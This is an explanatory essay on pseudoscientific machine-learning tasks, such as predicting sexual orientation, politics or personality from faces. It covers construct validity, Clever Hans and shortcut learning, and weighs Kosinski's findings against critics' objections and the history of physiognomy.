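# Pseudoscientific benchmark tasks and shortcut learning in machine learning

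## Tasks, constructs, labels and shortcuts

Machine learning builds software from examples. In its most common form, supervised learning, developers collect inputs with the right answers, and an algorithm adjusts a model (a program with many tunable numbers) until its outputs match those answers. Researchers then compare models on benchmarks, which combine a dataset with a score. Most benchmarks involve ordinary tasks, such as recognizing handwritten digits or transcribing speech. Others involve predicting things that are much harder to pin down. Researchers have trained models to infer a person's sexuality from a photograph, and entrants in one competition had to rank students by IQ and grades from a few short written answers. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020), a survey of how the field makes and uses datasets, calls such tasks pseudoscientific because they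 are based on the assumption that the prediction is possible and worth making. Models often score well on them anyway. Researchers disagree about what those scores mean, and understanding the disagreement requires a few terms from machine learning and psychological testing.

### Tasks and datasets

A task consists of an input, an output and a relation between them that a model should learn. The relation can be described in words (an "intensional" description) or by a set of input-output pairs that stands for the verbal description (an "extensional" one). A dataset provides these pairs. *Targeting the Benchmark* (Schlangen, 2020) drew this distinction for research on language, and Paullada and colleagues extended it to the rest of machine learning. In their example, speech recognition, the verbal description is that the output should transcribe the audio, and the dataset is a collection of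 recordings with transcripts.

The description of a task is usually informal and relies on unexplained ideas. *Language Tasks and Language Games* (2019), Schlangen's longer treatment, gives the example of translation, in which the second text in each pair must be a translation of the first. Readers can understand this description only if they already know what a translation is. In supervised training, the model receives only the pairs.

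Researchers have to turn a task's description into input-output pairs, and the meaning can shift on the way. If they want a model to recognise when one sentence entails another, they might ask paid workers whether a situation that sentence A describes well would normally fit sentence B too. That is looser than logical entailment, which requires B to be true whenever A is. Schlangen proposes verifying that each pair in the dataset is correct under the description, and validating that the pairs together are a fair example of the task. A collection of giraffe photographs with accurate captions would pass the first check, but would fail the second if the task were to describe images in general.

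### Constructs and their stand-ins

People can check which digit an image shows by looking at it, but they can't check a person's anxiety, intelligence or honesty that way. Psychologists call such attributes constructs. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". To measure a construct, a researcher has to choose something observable to stand in for it, and that choice is called the construct's operationalisation. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) gives the example of income as a stand-in for socioeconomic status. Income works tolerably for telling a chief executive from a barista, but badly for an artist with a small income and a large inheritance. In a machine-learning dataset, the stand-in becomes the label, which is the answer recorded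 for each example, whatever the source of that answer.

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support interpreting a score as a measure of its construct. Cronbach and Meehl illustrate such evidence with a hypothetical test, X, whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough for predicting sweating, but claiming that X measures proneness to anxiety requires more evidence, because X might instead measure academic ambition, which could also make students sweat over exams. Scores on X also correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness (0.45) and with an established anxiety scale (0.68), but hardly at all with social class or career aims, which makes ambition a less likely explanation. The case for X as a measure of anxiety rests on this whole pattern and on a theory of anxiety that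 predicts which correlations should appear and which should not.

A measure can prove sound even if it was first checked against a poor proxy. People first judged heat by touch, and they trusted early thermometers partly because the readings agreed with it. Mercury then turned out to behave more regularly than touch, physicists worked out why, and the thermometer replaced touch as the standard. Cronbach and Meehl call this bootstrapping. A model trained on doubtful labels could in principle come to be trusted in the same way, but it would need evidence of similarly regular, explainable relationships, which agreement with those labels does not provide.

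Jacobs and Wallach observe that computer scientists tend to focus on whether a model predicts well on new data, while quantitative social scientists ask whether the measurement is right. A model can predict well and still measure the wrong thing. Some American health systems used software to identify the patients who most needed extra care, and the software used the cost of care as a proxy for need. Patients who have trouble getting care cost less, however sick they are, so more accurate cost predictions would still have understated their need. In one such system, only 18% of the patients selected were Black, although Black Americans have worse health on average.

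The question also applies well outside health care. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for large language models. Of the benchmark articles, 78.2% defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were for concepts that researchers dispute or that have no clear definition. Only 53.4% of the articles gave any evidence of construct validity.

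### Honesty from photographs

Suppose a company wants software that tells honest people from dishonest ones by their portraits, a form of physiognomy, the old practice of reading character from appearance. The task is to say whether a person is honest, given a photograph of their face. Honesty is the construct, and the company uses the cheapest stand-in for it, paying ten strangers to rate how honest each face looks in 10,000 portraits. It labels a portrait "honest" if its average rating falls in the upper half. It trains a model on 8,000 portraits and tests it on the other 2,000, where the model's answers match the labels 90% of the time. The company then announces that its software detects honesty with 90% accuracy.

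This task can fail in three ways. First, the target may not be well defined. Honesty could mean telling the truth, keeping promises or not stealing, and someone who would never steal may lie to friends every day. Cronbach and Meehl describe two researchers who both study "aggressiveness". One means open assault by it, and the other also includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second researcher that a test works will convince the first that it does not. Two companies that define honesty differently would have the same disagreement, and more photographs would not settle it.

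Even with a definition (say, fewer than a fixed number of lies a year), the label may not record the target. The strangers' ratings record their impressions of faces. Pandeirada, Fernandes and colleagues (2022), in *Can I Trust This Person?*, report that people agree closely about which faces look trustworthy, but people can agree and still be wrong. The paper also cites a proposal that such ratings may reflect a general evaluation of the face. In *Similarities and Differences in Chinese and Caucasian Adults' Use of Facial Cues*, attractiveness accounted for much of the variation in how trustworthy a face seemed to participants. Smiles may matter too, since Galinsky, Erol and colleagues (2020), in *Do I trust you when you smile?*, note that earlier studies found a high correlation between how happy and how trustworthy people judge a face to be. A model that had learned to detect attractive,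 cheerful-looking people could therefore match the company's labels very well.

Even if the company had perfect labels, with a full count of the lies each person told in a year, the input might not contain information about the target. For example, a photograph of a coin before a toss doesn't reveal how the coin will land, even though the outcome is well defined and anyone can record it. Whether faces reveal anything about how often people lie is an empirical question. *Unfakeable Facial Configurations Affect Strategic Choices in Trust Games* summarizes the research as showing that face-based judgements have limited value, but cites some studies that suggest otherwise.

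These failures affect the score differently. A vague target or a mistaken label need not lower it, since the score only compares the model's answers with the labels. An input that lacks the target ought to keep the score near chance, unless it contains something else that correlates with the label. A high score therefore shows that the photographs contain something correlated with the label, but this may not be honesty. Suppose the honest portraits show people who handed in lost wallets and posed for a charity's website, while the dishonest ones are stills of thieves from shop security cameras. Lighting and camera angle would separate the two groups almost perfectly. A model that relied on them would be using a shortcut, which is roughly a rule that works on the dataset but fails where the intended rule would still work.

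### Clever Hans

The best-known example of a shortcut predates computers, and *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) describes it in detail. In 1904 visitors came to Berlin to watch Hans, a horse whose owner, a former mathematics teacher named von Osten, had taught him like a pupil. Hans answered questions by tapping a forefoot and moving his head. Asked to add two fifths and a half, he tapped nine and then ten. He seemed to find the factors of 28, spell German words with a number code, work out dates and identify the note that spoiled a chord. Experienced educators put him at the level of a child of 13 or 14.

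Von Osten charged no fee, and Hans also answered strangers when his master was away, which counted against the obvious suspicion of fraud. In September 1904 a commission of thirteen men, including the psychologist Carl Stumpf and a circus manager, reported finding no tricks and no signals of any familiar kind, and recommended further study. Stumpf's co-worker Pfungst then ran the experiments.

Pfungst reasoned that a horse that can calculate should be able to do so whether or not the questioner knows the answer. He alternated trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present did. When shown cards with numbers, Hans tapped the right number in 98% of trials when the questioner knew it and in 8% when the questioner didn't. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans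 got 3 out of 31 right. When the men repeated the sums knowing the result, he got 29 out of 31 right.

Hans therefore needed something from the people around him, and the next step was to find out which sense he used to get it. With large blinders on, he was right in 89% of trials when he could see the questioner and in 6% when he could not. Earlier tests with smaller blinders, which he could peer around, had persuaded several observers that he needed no visual signs. Pfungst found the signal by watching von Osten closely. After asking a question, people leaned forward very slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the number they expected, they jerked their heads up slightly, and he stopped. They did not know they were doing this. Pfungst confirmed the explanation by producing wrong answers on purpose. When he asked for three plus four and stayed bent forward until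 the fourteenth tap, Hans answered fourteen.

Hans's admirers had already noticed that he failed when the questioner did not know the answer. They explained that the horse could sense ignorance and lost respect for the person. As long as questioners usually knew the answers, further successes could not show whether this explanation was right or Hans was responding to the questioner's cues. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) lists "Clever Hans behaviour" among the terms used for shortcuts in machine learning.

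### What a held-out score can detect

The usual test in machine learning has the same weakness as the courtyard exhibitions. Developers split a dataset at random, train the model on one part and score it on the rest. This is a same-distribution test: the held-out examples come from the same process of collection as the training data. It does expose a model that has merely memorised its training examples. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out what it measures. Let f be the model, xᵢ and yᵢ the input and label of the i-th of n test examples, and ℓ a measure of how far an answer is from the label. The error on the test set is

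R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

and it serves as an estimate of the expected error

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

which is the average over all the examples that the same process could yield. The estimate is sound if the test data are independent of the model, if the examples are independent draws from a single distribution, and if there are enough of them. Honesty appears in neither formula. The y in them is the label.

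Such a test cannot reveal a shortcut that the training and test data share. Suppose one rule uses the intended feature, another uses the shortcut, and they give different answers on a proportion d of the examples. Their error rates can differ by at most d. If every honest portrait came from the charity and every dishonest one from a security camera, a rule that detected honesty perfectly and a rule that detected the type of camera would give the same answer for every portrait. Then d would be zero, and the two rules would get the same score even on a test set of a million portraits.

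*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example. A small network was trained to tell stars from moons in images where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. It did very well on new images with the same layout, but fell to random guessing when position no longer matched shape, because it had learned position rather than shape. At least three rules fitted the original images: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. Telling these rules apart requires changing the conditions, as Pfungst did when he kept the answer from the questioner.

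A high held-out score therefore supports the fairly narrow claim that the model will keep matching labels of this kind on inputs gathered in the same way. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that conclusions about the task itself need further premises, including that the learning problem captures the essentials of the task and that the data properly represent its categories. Most people would readily grant those premises for handwritten digits, but they are disputed for sexuality in a photograph or IQ in a short written answer. Researchers disagree about what a high score on such a task shows. Some conclude that the trait is detectable in the input and that the model detects it. Others reply that there is nothing definite to detect, or that the model has found a shortcut and failed to generalise.

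## The case that successful prediction shows a readable trait

Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford University, has argued with several co-authors that faces reveal traits most people consider invisible, such as political views and sexual orientation. They reason that if a model predicts a trait better than chance in people who were not in its training data, the input must contain information about that trait, even if people can't see that information and nobody knows what it is or how the model uses it. In *Author Note*, a reply to critics of their work on sexual orientation, Kosinski and Wang point out that human judges may do badly because they can't detect or interpret the cues, and that an algorithm may not have this weakness.

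The core of the argument is a mathematical fact. Let X be a photograph, Y its label and f(X) the model's answer. Information theory has a quantity, I(A; B), for how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B, and it is zero when the two are unrelated. The model computes its answer from the photograph alone, so the answer can't contain more information about the label than the photograph does:

I(X; Y) ≥ I(f(X); Y)

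If the answers track the labels of new people, the pictures must contain information about those labels. A critic who accepts the score has to accept this, but can still dispute whether the label records the trait, and whether the information lies in the face or in how someone took the picture. Kosinski and his co-authors have put most of their effort into showing that it lies in the face.

Some critics dismiss predicting traits from faces as physiognomy. Kosinski and Wang agree that physiognomists relied on superstition, anecdotes and racist theories, but argue that a claim made for bad reasons can still be true. They think the face displays character to some extent, although physiognomists were wrong to think they could judge it accurately. The same reasoning would apply to any trait that a model predicts, including criminality, which Wu and Zhang tried to predict from identity photographs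 in 2016.

### Three causal routes

An unexplained prediction is easier to believe if there are plausible ways for it to come about. Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang (2023), in *Facial recognition technology and human raters can predict political orientation from images*, propose three for political orientation:

- **The face shapes the mind.** People with large jaws tend to look dominant. Others treat them accordingly, and over time they may become more dominant, a trait that goes with conservatism.
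- **A common cause shapes both.** Twin studies attribute more than half of the variation in facial features to genes, and more than half of the variation in political orientation too.
- **The mind shapes the face.** Liberals tend to have more intense and more genuine smiles, and years of smiling leave a pattern of wrinkles.

The proposed mechanisms vary in strength. The twin studies, for example, would support a link only if some of the same genes affect both faces and politics, and separate heritability figures for each don't show that. Kosinski and colleagues concede that some of their mechanisms may be mistaken or have negligible effects, but they argue that there are so many, of such different kinds, that it would be extraordinary if none of them worked.

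That is a reasonable argument for expecting some link, but it would hold even if the link were far too weak to be useful, so the size of the link has to be estimated from data.

### Sexual orientation on a dating site

The best-known data come from Wang and Kosinski's 2018 paper, *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation*, which used more than 35,000 photographs of white Americans from a dating site. The labels came from the users, who had identified themselves as gay or straight. Wang and Kosinski argue that people looking for a partner have little reason to lie about this, and that correcting any wrong labels would probably raise the model's accuracy.

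Wang and Kosinski used an existing network that developers had built to recognise the same person in different photographs. Such a network converts a face into a list of numbers that stays roughly the same across pictures of one person. They trained a classifier to distinguish gay from straight people using these numbers, then tested it on photographs left out of the training.

The classifier scored 81% for men and 71% for women when given one photograph per person, and 91% and 83% when given five. Human judges did little better than guessing on the same faces.

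These percentages are easy to misread. They do not give the share of people whom the classifier labels correctly. The classifier assigns each face a score s, and the percentage (known as the AUC, or area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen gay person gets a higher score than a randomly chosen straight person of the same sex:

AUC = P(s(gay) > s(straight))

The 81% means that, given a photo of a gay man and a photo of a straight man, the classifier identifies which man is gay about four times in five. Guessing would give 50%.

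Outside the test, people don't come in pairs like this. Kosinski and Wang give an example of 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, using the five-photograph figure of 91%. Among the 100 men with the highest scores, 47 are gay, compared with seven in a random 100. Among the top 30, 23 are gay, and among the top ten, nine are. So the classifier is good at narrowing a search. But labeling the top 100 gay and the rest straight would mislabel 53 straight men and miss 23 gay men, classifying 92.4% of the group correctly. Labeling all 1,000 men straight would identify none of the gay men but would classify 93% of the group correctly.

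Some critics took this last point as a refutation. Kosinski and Wang are right that it isn't, because overall accuracy is a poor measure when one group is much smaller than the other. But their reply is a bit muddled, because it compares the 91%, which is a share of pairs, directly with the 93%, which is a share of people. With a single photograph, the AUC of 81% would put about 30 gay men in the top 100 instead of 47, if the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width.

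Kosinski and Wang give several reasons to think that the classifier relied on faces. The network was originally built to recognise people despite changes in lighting and pose, so its output should mostly describe stable facial features. The researchers cropped out the background, and when they mapped which parts of the image affected the answer, they found that it depended on the face rather than on any remaining background. The outline of the face alone gave over 70% for men and over 60% for women. The classifier also did about as well on a separate set of Facebook profile pictures. Two later studies with independently collected data, by Leuner in 2019 and Wang in 2022, also predicted sexual orientation from faces, and Kosinski and Wang count both as replications.

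Wang and Kosinski put the most weight on their results' agreement with the prenatal hormone theory, which holds that exposure to certain hormones before birth influences both sexual orientation and how masculine or feminine a face becomes. The theory therefore predicts that gay men will have slightly more feminine faces on average and lesbians slightly more masculine ones, and the faces that the classifier rated most likely to be gay differed in that way. This is the sort of evidence that Cronbach and Meehl wanted for a psychological test, a correlation predicted by a theory. Some of the differences, however, were matters of choice. The gay men had less facial hair, the lesbians wore less eye make-up, and the straight men and lesbians tended to wear baseball caps. The theory also predicts such preferences, but they are not part of facial structure.

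### Political orientation in the laboratory

Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang acknowledge that earlier studies, many of which used pictures people had chosen themselves, could not separate stable facial features from grooming, expression or head angle. In their 2023 paper, they try to separate them by controlling how the photographs were taken.

Researchers recruited 591 people, with an average age of 22, at a private American university. Each participant put on a black T-shirt, took off any jewellery and, if necessary, shaved. They wiped their faces until a fresh wipe came away clean, and pulled back their hair with pins and a headband. They sat upright in front of a plain background, breathed out slowly, relaxed their faces and looked straight into the camera. An assistant who did not know the hypothesis chose the best picture of each person and cropped it to the face. The participants also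 answered five questions about how they voted and how liberal or conservative they considered themselves, and the researchers combined the answers into one score.

The analysis again began with a face-recognition network, trained on 3.3 million photographs of 9,131 people, that turns each face into 256 numbers. Age, gender and ethnicity are visible in a face and can correlate with political views, so Kosinski and colleagues first predicted each participant's political score from those three traits and kept only the difference between the actual and predicted scores. For each participant, they then predicted this difference from the 256 numbers, using a model fitted to everyone else.

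The predictions correlated with the actual remainders at r = .22, with a 95% confidence interval from .15 to .30. The control for ethnicity was crude (white or not white), but the correlation was also .22 among the 436 participants whom all three raters classed as white. Gender, age and ethnicity together gave .23, and adding the face raised this to .31.

An earlier study by Kosinski, which used a million social media profile pictures, had reached .38. Kosinski and colleagues suggest that the drop came from a much smaller sample and the removal of self-presentation. They cannot say how much each contributed, so part of the earlier accuracy may well have come from how people chose to present themselves.

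They also had 1,026 online raters judge the same faces, and report that people did as well as the algorithm (r = .21). This is weaker support than it sounds, because the .21 comes from averaging eleven ratings per face. Only 145 faces had that many, which leaves a confidence interval from .05 to .36. A single rating correlated with the truth at only .02, and so did the average of thirteen ratings, which was available for 59 faces.

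### What a correlation of .22 means for one person

A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions line up perfectly with people's real scores, and 0 would mean no relationship. Squaring this study's correlation of .22 gives about .05, so the face accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in political orientation that age, gender and ethnicity leave unexplained. Guessing the average for every participant would give a typical error of one standard deviation, and using the face reduced that by a little over 2%, to .976 standard deviations.

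For a guess about one person, suppose that the model only has to say whether someone is more or less liberal than the median. If predictions and real scores follow a joint bell curve, the chance of being right is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

which comes to 57% for r = .22. A coin gets 50%. And it is often possible to do much better without looking at anyone's face. Of the 589 participants who named a party affiliation, only 49 were Republicans, so anyone who guessed "not a Republican" every time would have been right about 92% of them.

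The result is also well below the figures for sexual orientation. Kosinski and colleagues equate the .38 from the earlier study with choosing correctly in 72% of pairs, and the same conversion gives a little over 62% for .22.

Kosinski and colleagues compare their correlation of .22 with other well-known effects. Job interviews predict success at work with a correlation of about .20, and alcohol increases aggression by about .23. The comparison fairly shows that .22 is not trivial by the standards of psychology. But hardly anyone would say that an interview lets an employer read off how good a worker someone will be, and they agree that their algorithm cannot determine what any one person believes.

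### From students to politicians

A prediction that works on held-out students might still depend on something specific to that laboratory. Kosinski and colleagues therefore applied a model fitted to the white students to the official portraits of 3,401 politicians in the United States, Britain and Canada. The politicians had chosen their own pictures, most of them were smiling, and many were decades older than the students. The model's predictions correlated with party at .13 overall, .15 in the United States and Canada and .08 in Britain. At a correlation of .13, the model would correctly tell a liberal politician from a conservative one in about 57% of pairs.

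This is probably the best evidence for the position, even though the number is small, because the politicians' portraits are unlikely to share any quirk of the laboratory's lighting or camera. However, voters on the right seem to prefer candidates who look Republican, so politicians' faces may differ by party more than their voters' faces do. Kosinski and colleagues raise this as a weakness of studies that train on politicians. It can't fully explain their own result, because their model learned from students and what it learned carried over to politicians.

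Kosinski and colleagues had less success in identifying which facial features the network used. Liberals had slightly smaller lower faces, with a correlation of −.14, and a model using only this feature predicted political orientation with a correlation of .11. Eye colour, skin colour and the traces of expression that software could detect did not predict it. Kosinski and colleagues suggest that the network uses patterns too subtle to describe. They may be right, and the argument from prediction does not require an explanation, but without one the case depends almost entirely on how well the controls worked.

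### Personality and pay

The studies of sexual orientation and politics only predict a trait, but economists have also used predicted traits to study careers. Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, estimated the personalities of about 96,000 graduates of American business schools from their photographs. They report that these estimates predict the rank of the school a graduate attended, as well as their pay, job moves and advancement.

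Guenzel and colleagues used the "Big Five", the most common way of describing personality in psychology, which consists of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The model that predicts these traits from a face comes from a 2020 paper by Kachur and colleagues, who collected photographs and questionnaire answers from 12,447 volunteers and trained separate networks for men and women. Kachur and colleagues later expanded the sample to 128,453 people, and Guenzel and colleagues used the updated model.

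In Kachur and colleagues' validation sample, the photo-based scores correlated with people's own questionnaire answers at .14 to .36, which is about 2% to 13% of the variation in the questionnaire scores. In slides from February 2025, Guenzel and colleagues show that the lowest correlation was for openness in women and the highest was for conscientiousness in men, with seven of the ten above .2. In the March 2025 draft of their paper, they compare these figures with the correlations between self-ratings and ratings by co-workers and other peers, which range from .30 to .41. Strangers who have watched a short video of someone do worse than the model.

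The draft also reproduces blended portraits of people with very low and very high conscientiousness, and some of the differences are visible to the naked eye. These blends make the task look easier than it is, because a real photograph shows one person, usually somewhere in the middle of the scale. Kachur and colleagues, quoted in Biometric Update's *AI researchers say personality judgments can be made based on photographs*, say that studies with composite faces typically find stronger effects because blending removes the other differences between faces.

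For the careers, Guenzel and colleagues used profiles from LinkedIn, a networking site where people post their work history and usually a picture. In the March 2025 draft the sample is 96,909 graduates, with degrees from 2000 to 2023. For each outcome they fitted an equation of the form

yᵢ = α + β′Pᵢ + γ′Xᵢ + εᵢ

Here yᵢ is the outcome for person i (for pay, its logarithm), Pᵢ contains the five photo-based scores, Xᵢ contains the controls, and εᵢ is the part of the outcome the equation does not explain. They then ranked people by β′Pᵢ and compared the top fifth with the bottom fifth. A high value, which they call a "desirable" personality, indicates only a mix of scores that goes with higher pay in these data.

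Without controls, men in the top fifth earned 8.4% more in their first job than men in the bottom fifth, and the gap among women was 11.8%. Guenzel and colleagues then controlled for race, age, attractiveness, business school and features of the picture such as blur, glasses, smiling and signs of digital editing, which reduced the gaps to 4.3% for men and 4.7% for women. For comparison, the gap between Black and white graduates was 3.5% for men and 7.3% for women. Controlling for job category as well reduced the gaps between the top and bottom fifths to 2.8% and 4.2%. Most of the variation in pay remained unexplained, as is usual in such studies.

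The salaries are estimates from the data company Revelio Labs, whose statistical model uses job title, employer, location, experience and seniority. Two people who match on all of these get the same estimate even if one negotiated far higher pay. The result therefore reflects which jobs people hold, and it can't show that anyone earns more than a colleague in an identical post.

The graduates did not take a personality test either, as reported in Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where two of the economists work, so Guenzel and colleagues have to support the photo-based scores indirectly. They compared LinkedIn and business school directory photos of the same people, taken about eight years apart on average, and got very similar scores. This makes it unlikely that the scores depend on the lighting in a particular photo, but a measure of face shape would be just as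 stable as a measure of personality.

A more relevant check is whether the scores behave as questionnaire scores do, and in several respects they do. Conscientiousness goes with attending a better school and extraversion with attending a worse one, and for men both go with higher pay, much as in earlier research that used surveys. Some results are odd, such as agreeableness going with a better school for men and a worse one for women. Overall, the pattern is some evidence that the scores reflect personality, but it is hard to say how much. At least 87% of the variation in a photo-based score is unrelated to the questionnaire, and that part could be linked to careers in other ways, for instance through how employers react to a face.

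### The warning about privacy

Researchers who take this position usually present their work as a warning. Kosinski and Wang write that they were "terrified" by their results, since same-sex relationships are a crime in many countries and punishable by death in some. They say they built no new tool, only used off-the-shelf software and public data, and argue that the numbers ordinary face recognition software produces already contain information about sexual orientation. Companies had filed patents for reading traits from faces before the study appeared, so Kosinski and Wang thought keeping quiet would have left only the people at risk uninformed. As a precedent, they cite Kosinski's 2013 finding that Facebook "likes" reveal private traits. By their account, Facebook stopped making likes public by default within weeks.

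The warning depends on weaker premises than the claim that faces reveal traits. Kosinski and Wang argue that even if the classifier relied entirely on grooming and style, gay people would be hardly any safer, because many of those choices are unconscious and hard to change. A police force looking for gay men could use beards as easily as jawlines, but it would need a model that works on the photographs it has. The test on Facebook pictures is some evidence that a model of sexual orientation can work on different photographs. For politics, the correlation fell from .22 to .13 when the pictures changed.

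Weak predictions can still matter when someone makes millions of them. Kosinski and colleagues note that even crude estimates of people's character make online persuasion campaigns more effective. Suppose that a population is evenly split between liberals and conservatives, and a model's scores from faces correlate at .22 with political orientation. If a campaign selected the tenth of people with the most conservative scores, about 65% of them would be conservative. Targeting this group would save an advertiser money, even though the model would be useless for judging any one person.

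Guenzel and colleagues are more worried about hiring, and they state that their paper is not an argument for screening applicants by face. They consider racial bias the easier part of the problem, since a company can program its software to select equal shares of each group. It is harder to justify rejecting one white man in favour of another because of the shape of his face. Someone who worked to become more conscientious might get no credit, because the change would not show in a photograph.

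Kosinski and Wang doubt that privacy law can solve the problem. Laws can restrain large companies, but hackers and foreign intelligence services will ignore them, and few people are willing to cover their faces in public. They conclude that the safety of gay people will depend less on keeping their orientation secret than on living in societies that tolerate it.

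## The case that some tasks have nothing definite to predict

Kosinski and his co-authors start from a score and infer a trait. Their critics think the trouble starts earlier, when somebody assumes there is a trait to predict and builds a dataset for it. Paullada and colleagues describe how this happens. A researcher pairs photographs with sexual orientations, or short texts with IQ scores, and publishes the pairs as a task. The format is the same as for handwritten digits, with one right answer for every input, so it doesn't allow for the possibility that the question is a bad one. Models then beat a simple baseline by using some cue that correlates with the labels, and their success seems to confirm that the question had an answer.

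A shortcut is more misleading here than on an ordinary task. In digit recognition, a shortcut exaggerates the model's ability, but everyone already knew that people can read digits, whereas a model's success at predicting sexuality from faces is often the main evidence that the task is possible at all. Paullada and colleagues cite an audit by Agüera y Arcas and others, who concluded that a model trained on such photographs was picking up stereotypical choices in grooming and self-expression.

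Paullada and colleagues also accuse these tasks of essentialism, which means treating a trait as a fixed inner nature that shows on the outside. Better photographs might help if the model has found the wrong cue, but if sexuality is as fluid and subjective as they think, there may be no fixed quantity for any photograph to reveal.

### Theory, labels and causes

Andrews, Smart and Birhane (2024) give the fullest version of the argument in *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*. They begin by claiming that no inference is free of theory, and support this partly with the no-free-lunch theorems. To see the idea, suppose a model has to answer yes or no for three new photographs. There are eight possible sets of right answers, and whatever the model replies, it will average 1.5 correct answers out of three across the eight. With any number of photographs,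 the average is still half. A model can beat 50% only if some sets of answers are more likely than others and its built-in assumptions favour the more likely ones.

Researchers supply such assumptions when they choose the photographs, the categories and the type of network. If researchers don't state these assumptions, nobody checks them. Wu and Zhang described their method of predicting criminality as "free of any biases of subjective judgments". Andrews and colleagues think such a method is impossible.

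Andrews and colleagues next argue that a supervised model predicts the judgement of whoever supplied the labels. This fits the strangers who rated portraits for honesty, but it matters less for the dating site, where people labelled themselves and presumably knew the answer. For criminality, the label depends on the police and the courts. Andrews and colleagues argue that criminality is a human construct, so no objective signal of it exists apart from human judgement. But marriage is a human construct too, and a registry office can settle whether someone is married. Whether someone has a conviction is just as definite, though whether they have a criminal disposition is not. A dataset of convictions remains one even if a paper describes it as a dataset of dispositions.

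The argument ends with causes. Suppose a model predicts sexual orientation well. One explanation, B, is that shared biology shapes both faces and orientation, and another, G, is that gay and straight people groom themselves differently. Bayes' rule gives the odds between them after seeing the score, D:

P(B | D) / P(G | D) = [P(D | B) / P(D | G)] × [P(B) / P(G)]

If both explanations would produce the score equally often, the first fraction on the right is 1, and the odds are the same as before anyone trained a model. A higher score changes the odds only if it is more likely under one explanation than the other.

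Changing how the photographs are taken can help, and Kosinski and colleagues tried this in their laboratory study of politics, where grooming could explain little of the result. Andrews and colleagues reply that the features that mattered most to the network (the eyebrows, nostrils, outer lip and edge of the jaw) are the ones that change most when a head tips forward. This is a good objection because it could be tested, and they suggest using a bite bar, a device that holds the jaw still.

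But they add that even a bite bar would not be enough to establish a biological cause, which would require direct evidence of a biological mechanism. That standard is too strict. Epidemiologists became confident that smoking causes lung cancer largely from observational studies, well before anyone understood the mechanism in detail. They did it by slowly ruling out rival explanations one at a time.

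### Lavater and Lichtenberg

Reading character from faces, or physiognomy, is an old practice, and objections to it are nearly as old. Andrews and colleagues trace it to the Babylonians, who took facial features as omens of how a life would go. Aristotle practised it, while the Greek physician Galen complained that physiognomists called men with hairy chests hot-tempered without looking for the cause. In the eighteenth century the Swiss theologian Johann Kaspar Lavater made it popular again, teaching that good people are handsome and bad people ugly. Stark and Hutson (2022), in *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence*, describe how it later gave newcomers to Britain's growing industrial cities rules of thumb for dealing with strangers.

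Others tried to turn physiognomy into a science. Franz Josef Gall proposed in 1798 that the brain has a separate region for each mental faculty, and his followers, the phrenologists, read character from the shape of the skull. Late in the nineteenth century, Cesare Lombroso claimed to recognise born criminals by their facial structure. Francis Galton, a British statistician and a founder of eugenics, combined photographs of people charged with crimes to find the features they shared, but failed. Galton also wanted researchers to gather facts without theories that might prejudice them, much as Wu and Zhang did over a century later. Physiognomic ideas helped justify slavery and forced sterilisation. Nazi Germany forcibly sterilised more than 400,000 people, and after its defeat these ideas lost their public standing.

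This history is a reason for suspicion, but it can't show that the claims are false. The German physicist Georg Christoph Lichtenberg, who answered Lavater in 1778, made a more useful objection, because it concerns the evidence. He pointed out that whole academies had filled volumes with weather observations and still found it hard to tell whether the sun would shine in two days. Many more things influence a human life. They also mark the body inconsistently, since a movement that wrinkles one person's skin after a thousand repetitions will wrinkle another's much sooner. Lavater also offered no mechanism connecting faces to character, and Lichtenberg asked whether a man would start to enjoy other people's misfortunes if someone pressed his nose flat.

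Lichtenberg's remark about wrinkles applies to Kosinski and colleagues' suggestion that years of smiling mark liberals' faces. If he is right, wrinkles are an unreliable guide to any one person's habits. But they can still contain some information on average, and Kosinski and colleagues report only a weak correlation for politics. Forecasters have also become fairly good at predicting the weather two days ahead, so a system's complexity doesn't prove that prediction will always fail. Lichtenberg's objection is strongest against judging an individual by their face, which is what Lavater encouraged people to do.

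### Does a robust pattern have to mean something?

Kosinski and his co-authors can still reply that a model which works on new people must have found something real. Andrews and colleagues anticipate this objection. They accept that the models reached high accuracy on held-out examples, and that this implies robust patterns in the data, but they dispute the interpretation. They think almost any dataset contains patterns, since researchers would have to work very hard to produce data without any. Some patterns come from the world, and others from the way people collected, measured and labelled the data. More than one explanation will always fit the patterns a model finds.

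The answer refutes the claim that accuracy alone proves a cause, such as exposure to hormones before birth. It also refutes the essentialist reading. *Physiognomy in the Age of AI* (2023) describes physiognomy as the belief that appearance reveals a person's "essential nature", and a correlation with a questionnaire or a court record can't establish that anyone has such a nature. The answer doesn't refute the claim that a model will go on matching labels from the same source, which Andrews and colleagues more or less grant.

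Even people who care only about prediction need some idea of why a model works if they plan to use it on new photographs. A pattern that comes from the camera will disappear with a new camera. One that comes from fashions in facial hair may last a few years, and one that comes from bone structure should last much longer.

Andrews and colleagues go further and argue that acting on a model's output always means accepting a causal explanation. Their example is a bank whose software recommends refusing Black applicants more often. If the bank follows the advice, it treats the applicants as the source of the risk, although its own past refusals or harsher terms could have produced the same data. The argument is convincing for loans but less so for a campaign that sends leaflets to people its model rates as conservative, because the campaigners don't care why the model works.

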